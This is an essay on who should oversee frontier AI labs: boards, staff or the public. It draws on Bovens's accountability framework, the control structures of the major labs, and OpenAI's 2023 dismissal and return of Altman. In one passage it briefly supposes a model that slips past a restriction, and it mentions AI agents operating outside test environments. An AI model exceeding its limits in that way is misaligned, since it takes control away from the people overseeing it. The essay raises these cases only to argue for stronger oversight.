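# Who should hold a frontier AI lab to account: its board, its staff or the public

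## What it means for an AI lab to be accountable

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI systems at or near the highest capability of the time. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives decide when to train a more capable model, when to use it inside the company and when to release it to the public. If they decide badly, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares and had no say in the decision. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), sorts those harms by size, from bad health advice to a single user, through disinformation and job losses across a society, to threats to humanity as a whole. People therefore disagree about who should be able to question these executives and, if need be, overrule them. The candidates are a small board of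 directors, the company's own staff, and the public, acting through legislators, regulators and courts.

The word "accountable" is so vague that calling for labs to be accountable does not settle much. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that accountability was one of the "golden concepts that no one can be against", and that its positive associations had made it hard to use for analysis.

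### A relationship between two parties

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI lab, a plainer word for the forum is "overseer", meaning whoever the lab must answer to, whether a board, a regulator, a court or its own employees.

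Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens argues that consequences must at least be possible, because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information. A board that has never dismissed a chief executive may therefore still hold one to account, provided it really could dismiss them. Bovens counts fines, court orders, a ruined reputation and a veto over the actor's decisions as consequences. The overseer does not have to impose the penalty itself. For example, a national audit office can usually expose waste but not punish it, and leaves that to parliament. A later work, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, keeps the same steps of explanation, debate and consequences, and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's point that sanctions depend on a capability that somebody has to build.

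Much of what is called accountability falls outside this definition. A lab that publishes a long report on a model's dangers is still not accountable if no particular person or body can question the lab about it and act on the answers. Publishing the report is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition for accountability. Asking the public for its views beforehand is consultation, which lacks the element of judgement.

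Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at what an actor has done, from control, which includes giving orders in advance. Some of the feared harms from AI are irreversible, and a fine after a catastrophe would be little use. Bovens partly answers this problem by arguing that people who expect questions later tend to behave differently now. It is uncertain how well this works on a company racing its competitors, so a veto, which takes effect before the harm, probably matters more for AI labs than for most of the bodies he had in mind.

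Those bodies were public, mainly the institutions of the European Union. Their duty to explain themselves comes from delegation. Voters give power to a parliament, which passes it to ministers, who pass it to civil servants, and each answers to whoever gave them that power. Voters have not delegated power to AI labs, but Bovens does not require delegation. Courts and professional bodies hold people to account without having appointed them, and an organisation can take on the duty voluntarily, for instance by inviting an audit. The definition therefore applies well enough to private companies, but it leaves open who is entitled to oversee them, which is where people disagree about AI labs.

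Bovens distinguishes political overseers (voters, elected representatives, the media), legal ones (courts), administrative ones (auditors and inspectors), professional ones (peers) and social ones (interest groups and the people affected). All have some counterpart in the AI industry. Employees are the hardest to classify, because in an ordinary hierarchy they answer to their managers, and an engineer who demands an explanation from the chief executive reverses that. The closest category is professional peers, but AI engineers have no disciplinary tribunal like those for doctors.

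An organisation with several overseers faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because each overseer applies different standards. For example, an investor may condemn a delay that a safety inspector wanted. The overseers face a problem of many hands, because a decision passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who made it.

### Four questions for any overseer

The definition raises four questions about any arrangement for overseeing a lab: what does the overseer know, can it stop or punish the lab, is it independent of the people it oversees, and who does it answer to?

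Holding a lab to account requires knowledge, because an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot check it. The lab holds the test results, the records of what its models did and the internal arguments about both. Directors depend heavily on what executives choose to show them. Employees may know one project in detail but nothing about others, and the public knows only what the company publishes or the press uncovers.

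The power to stop or punish corresponds to Bovens's "consequences". An overseer's power in practice can differ from its power under the written rules. For example, it may have the legal right to dismiss an executive but find that investors, customers or staff will not accept the dismissal.

Bovens's definition allows a person's own superior to be the overseer, so it does not require independence. Independence still matters, because it is hard for people to pass judgement when their income or position depends on the verdict. OpenAI is an obvious example. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the arrangement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. As company directors, those nine therefore account for their conduct largely to themselves.

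In Bovens's chain of accountability, everyone between the voter and the lowest official oversees one party and answers to another, which leaves the question of whom a lab's overseer answers to. A company board ordinarily answers to shareholders. Nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein see this as a serious accountability problem because no shareholder can vote the directors out or sue them. Insulating an overseer from investors makes it more independent but also removes people who might have corrected it.

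### The decisions at stake

Five decisions matter most at a frontier lab, and they come up in roughly this order.

1. Starting a large training run. Training is the process that produces a model from enormous amounts of data, and a large run ties up thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company commits the money before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so an overseer at this stage has only a forecast to judge.
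2. Internal deployment, meaning the lab's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code or doing research. It may begin long before any public release, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.
3. Release to customers or the public. This is the most visible decision. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot get them back.
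4. Continued operation after an incident. Suppose a model has caused damage or slipped past a restriction. Someone must decide whether to leave it running, limit it or shut it down, and the company that holds the evidence is also the one that loses revenue.
5. A pause in training or deployment. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at one lab achieves little if its competitors carry on at full speed. An overseer with authority over a single lab can order it to stop, but cannot stop the others.

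Power over one of these decisions may not extend to the others. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures up to and including halting a release. But by the time a model is ready for release, the company has already trained it and may have been using it for months.

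### Boards, duties and votes

Most of the formal powers over these decisions come from company law. A board of directors is the small group with ultimate legal authority over a company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but leaves daily management to the executives, some of whom may also be directors.

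Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the company and its shareholders rather than their own. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the prevailing norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, as putting shareholders first, so that profit should win if it conflicts with safety. The courts soften this a good deal through the business judgment rule, which protects reckless boards nearly as well as cautious ones. Under the rule, judges generally do not second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest.

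OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a broader duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a three-way balance between stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these does not require the company to put its purpose first. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this legal form does little by itself, because a company can use the public's interest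 as a pretext while pursuing profit.

A controlling shareholder is a person or company with enough votes to decide shareholder elections alone. They may own less than half of the shares, because many technology companies issue a class of stock with extra votes and keep it for the founders. At Meta these shares carry ten votes each, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 would carry 130 votes and the other 87 would carry 87, giving him 60% of the total. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) gives the same figure. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) used data from the finance professor Jay Ritter to report that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10% over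 the previous four and a half decades. Stock exchange rules also exempt a "controlled company" from the usual requirement that most directors be independent.

A safety framework is a published policy that comes from the lab itself rather than from company law. It sets out which dangers the lab tests for and what the lab does when a model crosses a threshold, for example in its ability to help someone build a weapon. This gives an overseer a standard to judge the lab by, but the lab wrote that standard and can usually rewrite it.

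### Who controls each lab

At OpenAI, the Foundation's board appoints the directors of the operating company, but its power to remove them is a little less clear. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding about the company's restructuring, uses the word "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not for the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that follows the restructuring, therefore calls the power to remove directors non-exclusive. But Delaware's attorney general described both powers as the Foundation's alone, as Transformer reported.

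Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

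The other three labs have no comparable body above the board. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its leaders answer to Alphabet's management and board. *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* recounts that Google and Meta both went public with dual-class shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have since kept a majority of the votes between them. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Elon Musk's share of the votes after the company's June listing at about 82%, enough to decide the election of every director.

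| Lab | Who appoints and removes the directors | Who has the last word | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the company's | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority; shareholders for the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | Divided between the trust and the seven founders | October 2026, in the filing before listing |
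| Google DeepMind | No separate shareholder vote; Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet, where Page and Brin together hold most votes | Early 2025 |
| Meta | Shareholders | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | May 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders elect SpaceX's board, a majority of it through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each | Musk, with about 82% of the votes | June 2026 |

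Some dominant founders are harder to remove than others. A controlling shareholder usually protects a chief executive indirectly. The board has the legal power to dismiss, but the shareholder can replace the board, as the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk explained in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, and even if he then voted them out, the dismissal would have made the disagreement public. SpaceX's directors can't do the same. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk controls that vote, so he can't be removed against his will unless he first loses control of the shares.

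## The arguments for a board, for the staff and for the public

At SpaceX the founder makes the final decisions. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started from the idea that people with a duty to a mission should be able to overrule those who stand to profit.

### A board with a mission

In their critical paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write that this theory rests on three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do that, and that a few people who answer to nobody but themselves can represent society, provided they have the power to override the investors. Fried and Reiter call such people "guardians". OpenAI expressed the idea in its charter, quoted by Fortune (2023): "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

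The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give a reason to distrust investors, which they call "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies it to AI labs. If a listed company turns down a profitable but harmful line of business, a bidder may offer to buy everyone's shares at a good price, planning to enter that business and earn more. Many shareholders would rather the company stayed out of it, but each knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so they feel free to sell. The directors expect this and enter the business themselves, before a bidder can replace them. A board that shareholders cannot remove has no such reason to do so.

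Defenders of a strong board can also point out that directors can meet at a day's notice and look at unreleased test results, without the lab handing trade secrets or dangerous technical details to outsiders. Even Fried and Reiter accept that governments struggle to regulate a technology that changes this quickly, and that guardians inside the company could therefore benefit society. "The board can fire me; I think that's important," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview quoted by Analytics India Magazine, adding that the board should in time include all of humanity. The board fired him later that year, but he returned within days.

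A board's access to secrets does little good if the people who hold them work for the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how warnings were passed up at OpenAI at the time. Staff tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend action to the company's leaders and the board, or recommend none. The chief executive appointed that group. To check the chief executive, the board therefore relied on information from people the chief executive had picked.

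It is also unclear who would correct the trustees if they neglected their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a bad trustee. Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its creators had to name someone else to enforce its terms. According to the company's legal advisers, they chose the company itself and groups of large, long-standing stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who failed to stop a dangerous and profitable product.

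A defender can answer that giving anyone the power to remove the guardians would expose them again to the pressure they are meant to resist. Central bankers are hard to dismiss for much the same reason. But a legislature wrote the central bank's mandate and can rewrite it, whereas a lab's guardians follow a mission that the lab's founders wrote.

### "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Critics usually complain that guardians will do too little. Guardians need investors' money, the founders' goodwill and a staff paid partly in shares, they say, and so will give in to these groups. Fried and Reiter argue, with an ice cream company as their main example, that guardians may also do too much.

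When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

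The directors had tried to end sales they called contrary to the brand's mission, but their attempt led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt the investors and also defeated their own purpose. They count OpenAI as the second case. Its board put the whole company at risk by dismissing Altman. The attempt to remove him failed, most of the directors lost their seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing ventures.

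They attribute this to incentives. Investors can measure profit, so they can reward directors for it and replace those who fall short. "Benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to measure, and nobody has the power to replace guardians who pursue it badly.

This is a real weakness, but two failures among the three companies that Fried and Reiter could find are thin evidence for a general rule, and the Ben & Jerry's board worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

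In both cases, the guardians also failed because someone else was stronger, which could equally mean that they had too little power. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, drew a similar lesson. In an article for *The Economist*, summarised in Best of AI's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they concluded that a lab's self-governance cannot withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must regulate.

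Fried and Reiter prefer what they call a "kill switch", like the one at Anthropic, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians. They concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they doubt that stockholders would use it when humanity was truly in danger, since most would not object to the guardians' caution and the rest would fear a public outcry. That seems optimistic, because guardians matter most when people disagree about whether the danger is real, and stockholders have a financial reason to believe that it isn't.

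### The staff

The case for employees usually starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which is leaving an organisation one is unhappy with, and voice, which is staying and trying to change it. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied this to AI researchers and found the two closely linked, because managers have more reason to listen to complaints from people who might leave and would be hard to replace. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

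Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues forcefully for the staff, calling them "society's first line of defense and its last". One technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. The essay also argues that staff are closest to the technology, so they may spot flaws before executives do and know which fixes would backfire. It adds that they have less pride invested in past decisions and can act much faster than a government can legislate.

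The leverage that staff have because they are scarce may not last. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a finding by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is doing more of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, a researcher's threat to resign should count for less. The staff's knowledge would remain valuable, but on its own it would only let them warn people.

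The staff's financial interests are another difficulty. The Brookings essay assumes that employees care less than executives about the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues nearly the opposite. An employee on a plain salary prefers a stable company, because they would lose their job if a gamble failed and gain nothing if it succeeded. An employee with shares gains a great deal if the gamble succeeds. The chapter calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", because they want profit as investors do and can cripple the company by leaving. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh.

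The same chapter suggests that money explains why OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. It says this is speculation, and loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision would have produced the same threat. Whatever their motive, staff with that much money at stake have a conflict of interest as overseers. As a remedy, the chapter considers giving staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals and avoids accidents. But whoever measures safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Shares that staff receive after three years also do little to discourage risks that might take ten years to appear.

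Staff also owe their jobs to the people they would be overseeing, who can choose to hire people who agree with them. The Brookings essay itself mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers". Nobody outside the company chose the staff, either. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for democratising AI companies, supports giving workers more power. But it warns that employees often lack the information they would need, and that a small, highly paid elite will not necessarily act in the public interest.

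Most defenders reply that staff should work alongside other overseers rather than replace them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) says that action by workers "can and should complement" other forms of AI governance. Some workers agree. Belfield quotes two anonymous Google employees who called organising against one bad project after another an "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

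### The public

The democratic argument is that the people who bear the risk should have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, applies this principle to Altman's recent remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Nobody elected Altman to make that trade-off, even though he may be right about it. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The poll shows unease about the present arrangement, but it is weak evidence of what people would choose after hearing the drawbacks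 of regulation or a pause.

Labs sometimes answer that they already publish their principles. In January 2026 Anthropic released a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the document's seriousness but, like Bovens, does not count publication as accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about labs' voluntary safety commitments, because the labs write the commitments, choose the tests and report on themselves.

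Abiri also points to an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, contributed principles for an AI model. Roughly half of the resulting list matched Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. According to Abiri, the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can help to set a model's values, but it did not test the harder question of whether they could judge a proposal to halt a training run.

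Another argument for public control is that only a state can bind every lab in its territory. A board controls only one lab, and competition from the others can push it to weaken its commitments. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A law that applied to all the labs would remove that excuse, but only within one country's borders.

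Critics doubt that governments can oversee AI well. In *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Leung acknowledges the usual reasons for turning to states (they have political legitimacy, can pass laws and exist partly to provide public goods) but still considers them ill-equipped to govern AI. Kornbluh wants democratic control but thinks the current system is too slow, and notes that the US government has renamed its AI testing centre twice.

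The lack of expertise seems the easier problem to solve. Legislators already hire experts on technology they do not understand, such as jet engines. Voters and their representatives can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave specialists to measure it. The slowness of legislatures is harder to solve, because a lab may train and replace a model before hearings have finished.

The specialists may also come to serve the industry. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, sees a similar problem in the commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitments left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or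 impose penalties.

A government may also want the technology for itself. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Abiri takes the episode as proof that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, because the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage. The episode also shows a risk of public control, since part of the state was punishing a lab for keeping a restriction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a national AI project would have its own legitimacy problem, because one country would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity.

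Defenders of public control can reply that the state is made up of separate bodies. Courts and legislatures exist partly to restrain the military and the executive. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and states. Such an assembly would be harder to capture, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

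### Founders and investors

Some people would leave control where company law normally puts it. Founders understand the technology, can decide quickly and have their fortunes and reputations at stake. Investors at least pursue something measurable, and they can replace directors who perform badly. Every extra check also takes time and money that could go toward delivering AI's benefits, as Caputo concedes even while arguing for more checks.

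Founder control can protect a mission. Hart and Zingales list shares with extra votes among the ways a founder can keep a company from drifting towards profit. A founder who cares about safety and controls the votes can turn down money that an ordinary board would have to consider.

Large investors may have their own reasons for caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that pension funds cannot diversify away from harm that AI does to the whole economy, because they own shares in nearly every big company. A study of 52 listed US companies, mentioned in Just Security, found that those with formal accountability for risks to society had steadier share prices. But this may be because careful companies are more likely to adopt such accountability.

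The weakness of this position is that an investor can lose only the money they put in, while a serious accident could do far more harm to other people. The public also has to hope for a good founder. Like the guardians, a founder who can't be removed answers to nobody, but the founder also has a large financial interest in the outcome. Altman seemed to accept part of this after his return. He told TIME that OpenAI had never wanted a small set of people to control such powerful AI, and that "we clearly got that wrong".

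### Dividing the work

Every candidate has serious faults, so many proposals share the job among several. Anthropic already does this in part by dividing control between its trust and its founders. Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at the company could say no if its mission and its commercial interests conflicted.

Caputo proposes a way to make the board less dependent on the chief executive for information. The plan borrows from independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can be dismissed only for cause and do not rely on Congress for money. At a lab, the board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams, whose members would be protected from dismissal. The teams would report directly to the board and draw on a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. A safety researcher could then deliver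 bad news without risking their job. The plan would slow some decisions, and it relies on the board to defend it. If investors and staff can force out the board, as they did at OpenAI, the safety teams' protection may not last long. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

The Collective Intelligence Project proposes giving more people a role in governing the company. Its precedents include German firms, where workers elect some of the directors, and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it listed in 2021. A council of experts and ordinary citizens could also hold a board seat, or an outside organisation could own a "golden share", which would let it block specified violations of the mission. *Shared Code* also suggests that AI companies could build and co-own shared infrastructure, just as Visa began as a cooperative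 of the banks that used its payment network.

Of these, employee shares look least suitable for a frontier lab, because they give more votes to people who already gain from a rising share price. An elected staff director would give workers a formal vote without increasing their financial stake. *Effective Voice* (2020), a work on the governance of online communities, distinguishes this kind of direct power from voice that only tries to persuade those in charge. An open letter is an example of the second kind. But the other directors could still outvote a single staff director, who would represent the staff rather than the public.

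Just Security's essay calls for layers of oversight outside both companies and governments, including watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. Its author helped found the closest existing model, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. It now chooses its own members, though Meta picked many of the first ones and is still its only source of funds. The board also acts mostly after harm has occurred, which the essay considers too slow for AI.

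Another proposal is "regulatory markets", in which a government would license competing private inspectors and each developer would pay for their services. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose who certifies them. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money.

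Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent supervisors who can do more than inspect. The supervisors would work inside each lab with an employee's access, but a pool funded by all the labs would pay them, and no lab could dismiss them. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisors could ultimately stop actions on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. Labs could begin by contract, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think the arrangement would need a law to last.

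Their model is bank supervision, which they acknowledge can also fail. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of them. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

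## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

Unlike the Swiss regulator, OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it dismissed the chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, so outsiders now know far more about this dispute than about most boardroom fights.

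### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. Investors could not elect or remove the directors, who owed them no duty. In a 2018 term sheet, quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI told investors that the board's fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit" and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

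By 2023, Microsoft, the largest investor, had agreed to put in $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath (2026) quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, said that Microsoft's contract gave it rights to everything OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans.

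The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and only Sutskever was likely to join them. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

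### What the directors knew

OpenAI (2023) explained the dismissal publicly in a short announcement that gave no examples. It said that, after a review, the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the directors in doing their job.

In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the board's decision to dismiss Altman, four of which concerned safety. By her account, Altman had wrongly told directors that the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He had also wrongly said that the legal department thought a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need that review. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the review, and he had been slow to add an AI safety expert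 to OpenAI's own board. The other two matters were that he had not told directors about ChatGPT before releasing it, and that he had claimed McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though she had not said so.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The directors learned almost by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, when guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about it and he emailed colleagues to find out how it worked. Until then, Altman had counted as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

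Toner also described attempts to change the board's membership. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, although D'Angelo's business did not meet the definition of a conflict that the directors had recently agreed on. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had started to take oversight seriously.

In the autumn the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He sent it to the directors in a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks.

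Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had not checked much of the memo. For example, the memo claimed that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, but he never asked that executive about it. He also did not speak to several employees whom the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said, and he knew of no other director who had spoken to them.

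Besides the memo, the directors had their own knowledge of some of the conduct. McCauley, for example, knew firsthand whether she had asked for Toner's removal. But the file the board had when it decided to dismiss Altman relied heavily on one senior executive, and the board then chose that executive to replace him.

### Four days in November

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, and OpenAI announced it the next day with Murati as interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours.

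Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". By the weekend, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the remaining executives were telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him. Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the board's legal duty, which was to the mission and not to the company's survival. Sutskever said under oath that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances. The remark alarmed people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that a version of it appeared in the staff's letter.

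The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the others were more open to it. The talks were very brief, and he recalled that they ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised.

Murati had changed sides and was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. It also issued a second statement saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company, again without examples. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

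By Monday morning Altman and Brockman had jobs at Microsoft, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI to work under Altman. Employees began to circulate a letter in which they threatened to accept the offer unless the whole board resigned and both men returned.

Press reports give different totals for the letter because the number of signatures rose all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) puts the initial count at about 500. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday. Later accounts put the final figure above 750. The Associated Press, which obtained a copy, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but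 nobody has seriously disputed that nearly all the staff signed. Murati's name was first. Sutskever also signed, although he was still one of the directors the letter demanded resign. He later explained that he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, at first, to the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. Altman told staff, in a message published by OpenAI, that the company had not lost any employees or customers.

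### What the staff stood to lose

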